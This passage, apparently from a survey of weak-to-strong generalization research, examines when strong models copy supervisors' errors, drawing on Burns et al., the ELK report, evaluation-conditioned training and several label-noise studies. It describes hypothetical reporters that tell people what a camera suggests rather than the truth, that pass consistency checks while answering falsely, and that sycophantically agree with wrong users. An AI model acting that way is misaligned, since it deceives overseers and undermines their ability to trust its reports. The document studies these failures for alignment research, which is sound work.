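The fourth premise doesn't require human errors to be simple, because a student that already has a detailed model of people could reproduce complicated errors too. Burns and colleagues rely on this premise when they worry that a student might become a human simulator, a concern they call "imitation saliency". Their own large models had learned from human text but had no comparable training in imitating small models. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that their results may be too optimistic and suggest checking them with human supervisors, such as third-grade children labelling data for a strong model.

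Their worry comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a security camera will show after a given series of actions. Another part, the reporter, has access to the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on cases that are easy to judge from the video.

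Two kinds of reporter would do equally well on those cases. A direct translator puts what the predictor has inferred about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would conclude. If a thief steals the diamond and makes the camera show a fake image of it, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is still there. If the human labels contain any systematic mistakes, the simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces those mistakes.

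Christiano and colleagues argue that the simulator can become simpler to learn than the translator as the predictor grows. With a small predictor, the translator may be simpler, because it only has to locate the relevant facts in the predictor, while the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. As the predictor grows, that model of human reasoning gets no more complex, but translation does, because the predictor's concepts move further from ours. If the predictor models individual atoms, for example, the translator needs a definition of "diamond" or "person" in terms of atoms.

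They make the comparison more precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The human observers see only the number of live cells in each large block, and they think in terms of objects that move and collide. A translator has to store the exact cell pattern of every kind of object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. A simulator needs only the rules people expect objects to follow, and the length of these rules grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the simulator is the simpler program.

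In the Bayesian comparison of the previous section, a copy of the supervisor took *K* more bits to describe than the truth did. Christiano and colleagues' argument implies that *K* could be negative for a very capable model. The student would then give the copy a higher probability than the truth from the start, even if every label were correct.

When *K* is positive, reducing the number of errors helps a lot. The copy that takes 1,000 extra bits needs about 1,135 labels to overtake the truth at an error rate of 30%, but about 680,000 at one error in 10,000. Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to get such low rates. Training could penalize an answer only when people are confident it is wrong, AI critics could point out how a human judgment might be mistaken, and researchers could recheck the few examples that most influence the reporter. They consider these errors a smaller obstacle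 than a preference for the simulator that persists even with perfect labels.

The report goes through a series of remedies for that preference and gives a counterexample to each:

| Proposed remedy | How a bad reporter could still win |
|---|---|
| The person who planned the actions labels the outcome, and so knows more than an observer | It simulates a more thorough observer who still has only human concepts |
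| AI assistants teach people more about the world | Training may find knowledge that would cost far more to explain to people |
| People adopt the best available model of the world as their own | That model may have no concept of a diamond |
| Penalize complicated reporters | Translation may be more complicated than simulation |
| Penalize slow reporters | Simulating people may be quick enough on the training cases |
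| Penalize reporters that rely on late steps of the prediction | The predictor may settle what people will believe before it settles what is true |
| Penalize reporters that would work with many different predictors | It can check for its own predictor and answer nonsense for any other |
| Penalize inconsistent answers across cases | It can learn to pass the consistency checks |

A later proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* rewards reporters whose answers vary more. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a different story each time, always one that a person would find believable.

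Christiano and colleagues reject a remedy if they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, however unlikely that case is, so their counterexamples don't show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. They consider some counterexamples weaker than others, particularly those to the penalties on slow or inconsistent reporters. Christiano put the chance that a solution for every case exists at about 50%.

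The report also makes imitation saliency look harder to avoid. Burns and colleagues worry that a student will reuse a model of people that it acquired in pretraining. Christiano and colleagues argue in an appendix that blocking such reuse won't prevent simulation if simulation is simpler than translation, because the reporter can learn to simulate people on its own.

### What "worst case" can mean

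Even if all four premises were true, human errors would not be uniquely bad. In the subspace model, any error that lies wholly inside the student's space removes the gain, whether a simple preference for length or an intricate error in a feature only a very large network can compute. Hand-written rules and small models can also make such errors, as Lang and colleagues' word rule did for the student that only counted words.

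A student whose training stops early may avoid an intricate error but still learn a simple one, such as a preference for length. Simple errors are worse in that case because they are simple relative to the student's features, whether or not people make them.

Some supervisor errors do more harm than errors the student copies. Suppose the inputs fall into many small regions, each with a single correct answer, and the student must choose one of two answers for each region. If a supervisor with a consistent bias mislabels every input in regions that make up 20% of the data, the student is wrong on the same 20%. An adversary limited to mislabelling 20% of all inputs could instead mislabel 51% of the inputs in regions that make up 39% of the data. The student would follow the majority of labels in each region and be wrong on the whole 39%, almost twice its supervisor's error rate. The misfit theorem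 rules out such an increase in error under its own conditions, but those conditions don't cover a student restricted to two answers.

People could produce this pattern without an adversary. If 60% of annotators believe a common misconception and the rest know the truth, a student that always gives the same answer will give the wrong one, although 40% of its labels were right. Voting would make the labels worse, because the majority of five such annotators is wrong about 68% of the time.

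Many other human errors, such as accidentally clicking the wrong button at random, are much less harmful. In the half-and-half example above, a student with enough labels would be wrong on 10% of inputs, half as many as a single grader. Tiredness is less clear-cut, because a tired annotator may fall back on simple cues. The compar:IA paper raises a similar concern that users who don't read both answers carefully may judge by length, tone or formatting instead.

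Gaps in knowledge are harder to classify. The medical facts an annotator doesn't know depend on thousands of details, so the resulting errors aren't simple in the first premise's sense. A student could learn to reproduce them if it already had a good model of what people tend not to know. Whether it would have one depends on the fourth premise, which Burns and colleagues expect to hold for future models but did not measure.

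## The case that strong students resist human errors

The experiments that track copying most directly use small models as supervisors, and their results count against the four premises' prediction that a strong student will copy human errors. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, although training rewarded both for agreeing with their supervisors. People who expect strong students to resist human errors also argue that the truth may be simpler than any flawed version of it, and that a student that can predict an error may also be able to correct for it.

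### Larger students agree less with wrong labels

Burns and colleagues measured how often students of many sizes agreed with their supervisors on language tasks. Overall agreement was high, often well above the supervisor's accuracy, so the students must have copied some errors. But agreement fell as the students grew, and the trend was strongest on the inputs that the supervisor had labelled wrongly. The trend also held for cross-entropy, which depends on how much probability the student gives to the supervisor's answer. Agreement also fell with student size on chess puzzles and reward modeling data.

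A larger student has more capacity to reproduce errors, so a lack of capacity can't explain the trend. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least when fine-tuning data is limited. They cite similar findings from distillation, in which one model trains to reproduce another's outputs and often fails to match them closely. They also tried standard ways of keeping a student from fitting its labels too closely, such as stronger weight decay and dropout, and found no significant improvement. They note that such methods might matter more for a student that is good at imitating its supervisor.

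Lower agreement doesn't always mean higher accuracy. A chess position has many legal moves, so a student that rejects its supervisor's wrong move may choose another wrong one. On the chess puzzles, PGR and agreement both fell as students got larger. Some students with very weak supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same models did without fine-tuning.

Later studies only partly test whether the trend holds for newer models. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) also reports that larger students agree less with weak supervisors, and interprets this as a sign that they imitate fewer errors. But agreement also falls when a student departs from the supervisor's correct labels. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), larger students improved more, but a wide gap between supervisor and student reduced the improvement. These results measure improvement, so they don't show how many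 of the supervisor's errors the students copied.

The closest measurement is in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, which paired supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with students of 7 to 9 billion on 15 language tasks. On inputs that the supervisor got wrong but the student would have got right after training on correct labels, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 71.9% of the time, so it copied about 28% of those errors. The paper used the confidence loss, and ordinary training might have led to more copying. It didn't compare copying across student sizes, so it doesn't repeat the 2023 test.

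In the same experiments, a student gained less on tasks where its answers resembled the supervisor's before training. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap between the two models. This matters for human supervision because a student pretrained on human text may share people's mistakes from the start. The paper cites earlier work in which image classifiers trained on more data made mistakes more like people's.

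The main reply to the argument from size is the "imitation saliency" concern that the 2023 students, unlike future students supervised by people, had no prior training in predicting their supervisors. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case of easy imitation by adding the supervisor's label to every prompt, so that a student could copy it. The average PGR dropped from around 0.2 to 0.002. Predicting a person's judgment is harder than copying it from the prompt, so human supervision probably falls between the two experiments.

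More data could also weaken the students' resistance. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites a large study of language model distillation in which adding more labels from the weaker model eventually eliminated the gain, even when the capacity gap was large.

### Why the truth might be the simplest fit

A student that can predict people well might still learn the truth if the truth is the simpler explanation of its labels. Harris and colleagues write that developers might hope the feedback is so close to what people want that the simplest way to fit it is to adopt the intended behavior. They cite evidence that neural networks fit simple functions earlier in training, and that most of a network's possible weight settings produce simple functions. Pretraining could make the intended behavior simple for a student by teaching it the relevant concepts first.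 Irregular errors would then be complicated exceptions to a simple rule, and the student would tend not to learn them.

Harris and colleagues support this with a reward modeling experiment by Burns and colleagues. Before training on weak labels, the student learned to predict the text of the dataset's conversations and answers, without seeing which answers people preferred. This raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the researchers gave the ceiling model the same extra training. Harris and colleagues infer that familiarity with a task makes the correct signal simpler for the student than the supervisor's misinterpretations. But reading more answers could also give a student better features for length and tone. The supervisors were small models, so the experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger with human labels.

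The argument works best for irregular errors. Harris and colleagues expect simple, systematic errors such as sycophancy to remain. A student can learn these without giving up the truth, by adding a short rule for the bias, such as "choose the better answer unless the other one is much longer". The simplicity of the truth doesn't favor the truth alone over the truth plus the rule, because both include it. The choice between them depends on how many bits it takes to state the rule and how many the rule saves in describing the supervisor's labels.

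The earlier grader has a 20% error rate, half from shared bias and half from slips. Suppose the student can recognize the 10% of inputs that the bias affects. If it treats all the errors as slips, each label takes 0.72 bits on average to encode. If it learns the rule behind the bias, it predicts the labels on those inputs perfectly and needs 0.50 bits for each of the others, or 0.45 bits per label overall. A rule that takes 50 bits to describe therefore saves more bits than it uses after about 186 labels. The dataset of votes on search chatbots described earlier has over 12,000.

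### Telling the student who is judging

Harris and colleagues' method, evaluation-conditioned training (ECT), lets the student learn the bias but ties it to a description in the prompt. During training, each prompt describes the evaluator whose standards shaped the feedback, including any known flaw. The student can then learn which answers each kind of evaluator rewards. After training, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any described during training.

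The first experiment used political writing. The researchers generated responses with a progressive or conservative slant, either strong or moderate, and fine-tuned three versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on them. They trained one version with the correct description of each response's slant, one with shuffled descriptions and one with no descriptions. They then tested the models on 1,350 new pairs of prompts that asked for opposite views on the same topic, giving the ECT model the description "unbiased".

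| Model | Even-handed responses |
|---|---|
| No descriptions | 49.8% |
| Shuffled descriptions | 49.4% |
| Correct descriptions (ECT) | 64.8% |
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 82.0% |

ECT restored a little under half of the even-handedness that ordinary training on slanted text had removed. The model trained with ECT also refused fewer requests than any other model. One Claude model wrote the training responses and a related one graded the results, so Harris and colleagues treat the scores as evidence only of the direction of the differences, not their size.

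In the second experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. The reward depended on a suggestibility score *s*, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 during training:

| | Model answers "correct" | Model answers "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| User is right | 1 or *s*, whichever is larger | 0 |
| User is wrong | *s* | 1 |

If *s* is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, its average is 1. A model that isn't given *s* then gets the same average reward for agreeing with a wrong user as for correcting one, and always agreeing is a much simpler rule than telling the truth. A model that is given *s* can learn to agree with a wrong user only when *s* is above 1.

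With the description set to zero suggestibility, a value that never occurred in training, the ECT model was 73.8% accurate on average, compared with 51.5% without descriptions and 48.4% with shuffled ones. Its false-positive rate (wrongly accepting the user's answer) was 21.6%, compared with about 48% for both controls. But while six of the nine ECT runs learned to use the description, the other three stayed as sycophantic as the original model.

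The addition task was easier in one respect than learning from real human feedback. Whenever *s* was below 1, the reward favored correcting a wrong user, so the student had many examples of honest behavior to generalize from. The political experiment had no unbiased examples, and ECT recovered only part of the lost even-handedness there.

Both experiments also relied on accurate descriptions of evaluators who differed from one another. If all annotators overrate long answers and nobody has noticed, the descriptions won't include this bias, and the student will have no basis for treating it as a flaw. ECT is therefore suited to biases that researchers can already describe.

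### Modelling the supervisor's mistakes

A student that has learned both the truth and a rule for the supervisor's bias could in principle report only the truth. One proposal is to have the student predict both the supervisor's label and the correct answer for each input. For example, it might predict that flattery will raise the score a person gives without making the answer better. It might even predict that flattery will lower the true score, because people dislike being manipulated once they notice it. The student could also look for cases where its theories about the supervisor make different predictions, and ask people about them.

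This would make a predictable error an advantage, since the student could correct for it. But a student that learns to predict the supervisor better without learning which of the supervisor's labels are wrong could end up worse off, because it would copy mistakes that a poorer imitator would miss.

The difficulty is that training scores only the prediction of the label. The probability that a person approves an answer is

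P(approve) = P(good) × P(approve if good) + P(bad) × P(approve if bad)

and the labels reveal only the left-hand side. Suppose people approve 80% of long answers. Perhaps 80% of those answers are good and people judge them perfectly. Or perhaps only half are good, and people approve all the good ones and 60% of the bad ones, which also gives 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. Both explanations fit the approval rate equally well, and collecting more labels of the same kind won't separate them. Adding supervisors doesn't necessarily help, since Li and Cai prove that even complete knowledge of how supervisors' errors overlap leaves a whole range of possible student errors.

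Outside knowledge can identify a bias, and Burns and colleagues list several standard corrections for known biases, such as training to improve performance on the group the model serves worst, adversarial training and editing the model directly. Researchers still have to decide how much of a preference is a mistake, which was unclear in the case of the lawyers who favored longer documents.

Burns and colleagues call their setting a particularly difficult debiasing problem because the bias is unknown. Some methods look for unknown biases by clustering examples, or by retraining on groups where the model's loss is high. With weak labels, though, a high loss may mean the student has correctly rejected a wrong label. Retraining on those examples would then teach it the supervisor's error.

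The student itself can also be a source of outside knowledge. Wen and colleagues describe a method, found by their AI agents, that starts with the untrained student's prediction for each example. The method then estimates how often the supervisor errs on different kinds of examples, using features such as the supervisor's confidence and how consistent the student's predictions are when the prompt is reworded. It combines the predictions and error rates using Bayes' rule to produce corrected labels. The student trains on these labels, and the method repeats the estimate with the student's new predictions.

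Suppose the student gives a long answer a 20% chance of being good, and the supervisor approves it. If the method estimates that the supervisor approves 95% of good long answers but also 60% of bad ones, the corrected probability is

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.28

and the student overrules the label. For short answers, where the supervisor might approve only 10% of the bad ones, the same calculation gives 0.70 and the label stands. But if the student shares the preference for length and starts at 80%, the result for the long answer is 0.86, and the error survives. The method would probably also underestimate the supervisor's error rate on long answers in that case, because the student's opinion would seem to confirm the labels.

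On a dataset of chat preferences, the method reached a PGR of 0.78, compared with 0.23 for the best earlier method that the researchers tuned by hand. The agents could check their scores on the test set as often as they liked, so 0.78 may be too high. When Wen and colleagues tried the method with Claude Sonnet 4 on another set of preference data, accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, within the noise. The model's own preferences between answers were too weak to correct the labels, possibly because the researchers hadn't found a good way to elicit them. In another test, an idea that relied heavily on the student's answers before training worked for mathematics but failed for code, where those answers were much worse.

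### The confidence loss

The confidence loss also relies on the student's own opinion, but without modelling the supervisor. Burns and colleagues mix each weak label with the student's current answer, rounded to 0 or 1, and train the student towards the result:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's answer

The cutoff for rounding is set so that half of the examples in each batch count as 1, which suits these tasks because the two classes are about equally common. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first 20% of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

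If the supervisor gives "yes" a 70% probability but the student's rounded answer is "no" (0), the target at α = 0.75 is 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175. Training then pushes the student towards a confident "no", although the label favored "yes". Once α exceeds one half, the target is always on the side of the student's answer, however confident the supervisor is. For the largest students, α passes one half after about 13% of training. From then on, the weak labels can only moderate the student's confidence in its current answers, although those answers can still change as it learns from other examples.

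On the language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. Agreement with the supervisor fell, mainly because the students copied fewer errors. In a few settings, the students matched the correct answers more often than they matched the supervisor, whose labels they had trained on. *weak to strong*, a report by EleutherAI's interpretability team, tested several changes to the training method on newer open models and 21 datasets. Only a version of the confidence loss showed possible signs of a consistent benefit.

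The loss helps if the student's early answers are more accurate than the labels that contradict them, but can do harm otherwise. Burns and colleagues found that for smaller students it did slightly worse than ordinary training, and that it could hurt performance on datasets where larger models do worse even with correct labels. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), Lang, Huang and Li trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on labels from two supervisors. The table gives PGR in percent for three tasks: science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and commonsense reading comprehension (CosmosQA). The last column shows results for their method.

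| Supervisor | Task | Ordinary training | Confidence loss | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 46.0 | 61.0 | 64.8 |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 3.9 | −10.8 | 14.9 |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 21.4 | 27.5 | 35.2 |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 44.8 | 59.4 | 70.8 |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 17.6 | 32.9 | 40.7 |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 21.2 | 20.9 | 44.6 |

On BoolQ with GPT-2 as supervisor, the confidence loss left the student less accurate than its supervisor (62.2% against 64.9%). With the better supervisor, the loss nearly doubled the PGR on the same task. The student may have learned many wrong answers from GPT-2's labels early on, which the loss then reinforced.

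A human-like bias could cause the same problem. Suppose pretraining has given a student a preference for long answers, and a careful annotator gives a long, bad answer only a 10% chance of being good. If the student predicts that the answer is good, the confidence loss at α = 0.75 sets the target to 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.775, so training on a correct label reinforces the student's mistake. The confidence loss also did little when the supervisor's opinion was in the prompt, with an average PGR of 0.046 (margin 0.108), compared with around 0.8 on the original tasks.

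Even without a shared bias, a student that favors its own predictions over its supervisor's labels can reject labels that are correct. The experiments with 7- to 9-billion-parameter students included inputs where the supervisor was right but the student model would have been wrong after training on correct labels. Students trained with the confidence loss were right on only 42.2% of those inputs, so they rejected more than half of the supervisor's correct labels there.

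For the selective method in the table, Lang, Huang and Li train a classifier to predict whether the student can answer a question correctly. If the score is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on the weak label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. The method did better than the confidence loss in all six comparisons, and the classifier was still useful when trained on a different task.

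That classifier needs correct answers from at least one other task to learn when the student is right. If those answers came from people who shared the student's preference for length, the classifier would learn to label the student as right on inputs where both the student and those people are wrong.

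## What happens when only the kind of error is changed

If learnable errors limit the gain, two equally accurate supervisors should produce different students when only one of them makes errors the student can reproduce. In a theoretical example by Li and Cai, supervisors with the same average squared error of 5 lead to a student error of either 3 or 6. Testing the claim on trained models requires tasks with known answers, so that experimenters can choose which labels are wrong without changing how many. Burns and colleagues ran three experiments of this kind.

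### Errors the student can copy exactly

The first experiment used the science questions in SciQ. The researchers recorded the internal features that a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family computed for each question. Each supervisor was a linear classifier that used only the first *k* features. It trained on 10,000 questions and labelled the remaining 13,000. The students were also linear classifiers but could use more features, so a student could match its supervisor exactly by giving the extra features zero weight. In the misfit account, all of the supervisor's error therefore lies inside the student's space.

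Students barely improved on these supervisors. On test questions, the students agreed with them far more often than the supervisors were right, so the students must have copied errors. Agreement was still below 100%, probably because the students were trained on limited data with a light penalty on their weights.

The researchers then flipped some of the correct labels at random until the full set was only as accurate as the supervisors' labels. Students trained on this set became much more accurate than the labels in it.

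The last version combined the two kinds of error. Burns and colleagues took the supervisor with 300 features and added various amounts of random noise to its labels. The students came close to the accuracy of the supervisor without noise. Suppose this supervisor was 80% accurate and the noise flipped 20% of its labels. The labels would be right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, and the student would reach about 80%. The student removes the random errors and keeps the errors it can represent, like the student of the graders who share a bias. A test with language models is consistent with this. When the researchers added random noise to a small model's labels, students reproduced those labels less well early in training but ended up no more accurate.

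One remaining difference between the supervisors is where their errors fall. Random flips affect easy and hard questions alike, whereas a classifier with few features probably makes most of its mistakes on hard ones. The student is less confident on hard questions, so a wrong label can influence it more easily, even if the errors follow no rule.

Models can also do poorly on hard inputs when every training label is correct. In another experiment, Burns and colleagues trained models only on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. The models did well on average, but on puzzles rated 2000 or higher they did no better than models without this training, and sometimes slightly worse. A supervisor that is unreliable on hard inputs therefore gives the student errors to copy and also too little information about those inputs.

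### Six ways to place the same number of errors

For the second experiment, Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels for each language task, all with the same error rate as a small model's labels. One set was the small model's own labels. For the others they started from the correct labels and flipped a chosen subset:

| Labels that are wrong | What a student must recognize to copy the errors |
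|---|---|
| Those the small model gets wrong | The small model's weaknesses |
| A random selection | Nothing predicts them |
| Those on the longest prompts | Length above a cutoff |
| Those on the shortest prompts | Length below a cutoff |
| Those the ceiling model is least confident about | Which inputs are hard |
| Those the ceiling model gets right with most confidence | Which inputs are easy |

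PGR varied widely between the sets, and so did the benefit of methods meant to raise it. With the small model's errors, students often showed the late overfitting described earlier. With errors on the longest prompts, they overfit much faster. With random errors, they often kept improving throughout training, because they learned the correct labels but not the flipped ones.

The students learned a length cutoff, which takes very few bits to describe, sooner than they learned a small model's more complicated errors, although both sets contained the same number of wrong labels. This is good evidence for the account based on training time.

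The experiment is weaker evidence about people who prefer long answers. Someone who approves every long answer is wrong only about the bad ones, whereas in the experiment every label on a long prompt is wrong. A student that copies the experiment's errors therefore has to work out the right answer and then reverse it. The two rules also affect different amounts of data. An experimenter gets a 30% error rate by flipping the labels on the longest 30% of prompts. If half of the long answers are good, a person who approves all of them reaches that rate only when 60% of answers count as long.

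Length may also be related to difficulty. When Burns and colleagues had GPT-4 rank questions by difficulty for a different experiment, it tended to rank longer questions as harder. They note that smaller models may find those questions easier because they give more context. Flipping labels on the longest prompts and on the shortest may therefore place the errors on inputs of different difficulty.

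### The same errors, made easier to copy

The third experiment, described earlier, avoids this problem. Burns and colleagues wrote the supervisor's verdict into each prompt, and average PGR fell almost to zero. The supervisor made the same number of errors on the same inputs, and the only change was that its errors were easier to copy. With the confidence loss, several tasks still showed a real gain, but most did not.

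Some of this drop may come from deference the student had before training. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, gave a pretrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters two solutions to a school mathematics problem, one right and one wrong. They added a remark attributing one of the two answers, chosen at random, to a professor. They tried several methods for getting the model to pick the correct solution, none of which used labels from a weak supervisor. Most of the methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. So a verdict in the prompt is easy to copy both because the student can read it and because the student already leans towards stated opinions.

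### Other comparisons with random errors

The medical-imaging study by Xu and colleagues, the source of the earlier radiograph example, tested whether a supervisor model's errors harm a student more than random errors do. The supervisor was BiomedCLIP, a model that matches medical images with text. For comparison, the researchers randomly corrupted correct labels at BiomedCLIP's error rate. They scored students by AUC, the probability that a student ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one.

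On tissue images (27.2% of labels wrong) and skin lesions (20.5% wrong), students trained on BiomedCLIP's labels scored 0.08 to 0.20 lower than students trained on labels with random errors. On chest X-rays (28.3% wrong), the students trained on BiomedCLIP's labels scored 0.027 to 0.044 higher.

The number of labels can't explain the reversal, since the skin and X-ray students both had 5,000. Perhaps BiomedCLIP's wrong labels still carry some information about the image, unlike random ones, because it confuses lung findings that look similar or often occur together. The X-ray task has 15 classes, which allows many such confusions, while the tissue task has only two. But the skin task has eight classes and shows no such benefit, so this can be only part of the explanation.

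Random errors do especially little harm when there are many possible answers. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) trained models on arithmetic problems with long numbers and replaced some of the correct answers with random numbers of the same length. The models still did well with up to 80% of the answers corrupted. The wrong answers are spread over so many possibilities that the right one stands out even if it makes up only a fifth of the labels. In a yes-or-no task, no method could learn from labels that were 80% wrong without the information that most of them were wrong. Models trained on their own answers did worse than models trained on answers with random errors, even when the two sets of answers were similarly accurate and the amount of data and training was the same.

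In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, by contrast, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) found that random errors did more harm than a model's own. They had a pretrained model label a dataset without supervision, using a method called internal coherence maximization (ICM). ICM searches for labels that the model can easily predict from one another and that obey simple rules of logic, such as that two different answers to a sum can't both be right. The researchers then took the correct labels and corrupted them at random until they were only as accurate as the ICM labels. They put each set into the prompts of Llama models as worked examples, and the ICM labels led to substantially better answers every time.

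This looks like a direct counterexample to the thesis that learnable errors are worse, since a model's own errors should be about the easiest for it to learn. But the supervisor and the student are the same model here, so the student would probably make many of those errors anyway and loses little by copying them. The prompts also held few examples, 160 on one of the tasks, which gives random errors little chance to average out. By the bound that Diochnos proves for random noise, a 20% error rate multiplies the number of labels needed by 1/(1 − 0.4)², or about 2.8. The thesis applies to training with plenty of labels, and random errors may well do more damage when there are only a few dozen or a few hundred.

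### Supervisors trained on a misleading cue

A supervisor can also go wrong because its training data contained a misleading pattern, called a spurious correlation. For example, most photographs of cows show pastures and most photographs of camels show deserts, so a classifier may learn to rely on the background. Photographs that break the pattern, such as those of cows in deserts, form a minority group. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) study a supervisor that trains on one mix of majority and minority examples and then labels a possibly different mix for the student.

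The analysis uses a regression model in which the correct answer depends only on core features, such as the shape of the animal. Each model's representation also contains products of the core features with cues about the group, such as the background. The student's representation contains no more of these cues than the supervisor's, and usually fewer. Both models can represent the correct answer exactly, but the supervisor errs because it trained on a limited number of noisy labels.

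Let η_ℓ be the share of the minority group in the supervisor's training data, η_u its share in the inputs that the supervisor labels for the student, and η_t its share in the test data. The formulas are simplest if the student's cues are unrelated to the supervisor's and the student has very many weak labels. Up to a common factor, the errors are then

supervisor error = *p* + *M*(η_t − η_ℓ)²

student error = 1 + *M*(η_u − η_ℓ)²

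Here *p* is one more than the number of cues in the supervisor's representation, and *M* is the squared distance between the groups' average cues, relative to the spread within each group. The student does worse than its supervisor if

*M* × [(η_u − η_ℓ)² − (η_t − η_ℓ)²] > *p* − 1

The supervisor's answers are most reliable near the average background in its own training data, just as a fitted line is most reliable near the middle of its data. A student without access to the supervisor's cues learns the supervisor's answers averaged over the backgrounds in the weakly labelled data. If the average background in that data is far from the average in the supervisor's training data, the averaged answers the student learns are unreliable.

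The next table gives the results for *p* = 2, *M* = 20, a supervisor trained with a minority share of 0.4, and a balanced test set. The supervisor's error is 2 + 20 × 0.1² = 2.2 in every row.

| Minority share in the student's data | Student error | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | −0.6 |

With a share of 0.1, the student does not recover, however many weak labels it is given. Liu and colleagues prove that when the two shares are equal, enough weak labels always produce a gain, however unbalanced the data. The gain shrinks as the student's cues become more like the supervisor's, and the best mix for the student can then shift away from the supervisor's mix.

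The researchers checked these predictions on four image datasets with spurious correlations. Bird types were correlated with backgrounds in one dataset, age with gender in another, objects with backgrounds in the third, and pets with indoor or outdoor scenes in the fourth. The supervisors and students came from five pretrained vision networks. The researchers froze these networks and trained only the final classifier.

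When the supervisor was trained on balanced groups, students gained more as the minority share in their own data rose. When the supervisor was trained on the original data, where the minority share was 5% or less, students whose data had the same imbalance still gained on all four datasets. Balancing the students' data made the gain smaller. So training on a misleading pattern does not by itself rule out a gain, and correcting the imbalance at only one stage can reduce it.

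These experiments hold the supervisor fixed but not the accuracy of the labels the student sees. A supervisor that relies on backgrounds is probably wrong more often on the minority group, so adding minority examples also adds wrong labels. The theory also leaves out an important case, because it covers only supervisor errors that more labelled data would remove. A supervisor that always relied on the background, however much data it had, could pass that reliance on to the student at any mix.

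Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy for mismatched data. After ordinary training on the weak labels, they keep the examples on which the student is most confident and train it again on the weak labels of those examples. The second round uses a gentler loss,

(1 − *P*^*q*)/*q*

where *P* is the probability the student gives to the weak label and *q* is between 0 and 1. As *q* approaches 0 this becomes cross-entropy. If the student gives a weak label a probability of only 1%, cross-entropy is 4.6, but the gentler loss with *q* = 0.7 is about 1.4, so a label that flatly contradicts the student has less influence.

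Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 combinations of models, datasets and mixes. The mean relative improvement ranged from 4.3% to 11.7% across the datasets, and accuracy on the worst-off group rose by 21% on the bird images. Average accuracy was 2.7 to 5.1 points lower without the selection of confident examples, and 0.5 to 3.5 points lower when cross-entropy replaced the gentler loss.

With a biased supervisor and balanced data, the selection works partly by discarding minority examples, which brings the student's mix of examples closer to the supervisor's. All three failures occurred in that setting. The method also depends on the student being less confident where the labels are wrong. If the student had confidently learned the supervisor's reliance on backgrounds, the selection would keep the examples that taught it that reliance.

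### Human cues and human labels

The planted errors so far are random flips, length cutoffs and backgrounds. Canavan and colleagues tried cues closer to human judgement, to see which ones a pretrained model would learn in place of the truth. The professor's opinion, described above, lowered most methods' scores by over 10 points. Extra exclamation marks and question marks in one of the two solutions mostly lowered them by less than 5 points, and a change of grammatical tense by less than 2.

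They also used statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each with a label for factual correctness and an unrelated label for political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the answers from nearly all methods still matched political leaning better than correctness. Pretrained models evidently represent some cues of the kind behind human errors very prominently, which is a premise of the argument that human errors are the worst kind. But no student in these experiments was trained on biased labels, so the results show which biases a student might pick up easily, not how much it would copy.

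A test by Wen and colleagues points in the other direction. TruthfulQA is a set of questions to which many people would give a popular but false answer. If a model pretrained on human text found the popular view more natural than the truth, a search for the most coherent labels should settle on the misconceptions. In fact, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that learned from its own ICM labels was about as accurate as one that learned from correct labels:

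| Source of the labels | TruthfulQA | Author's gender | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 92.0% | 80.5% | – |
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 77.0% | 65.2% |
| One human per example | – | – | 65.5% |
| The model itself, by ICM | 90.9% | 79.7% | 68.0% |

The result could be too favorable, because the questions have been public since 2021 and the model may have seen them and their answers in pretraining. Wen and colleagues can't rule this out because they don't have access to the Llama training data.

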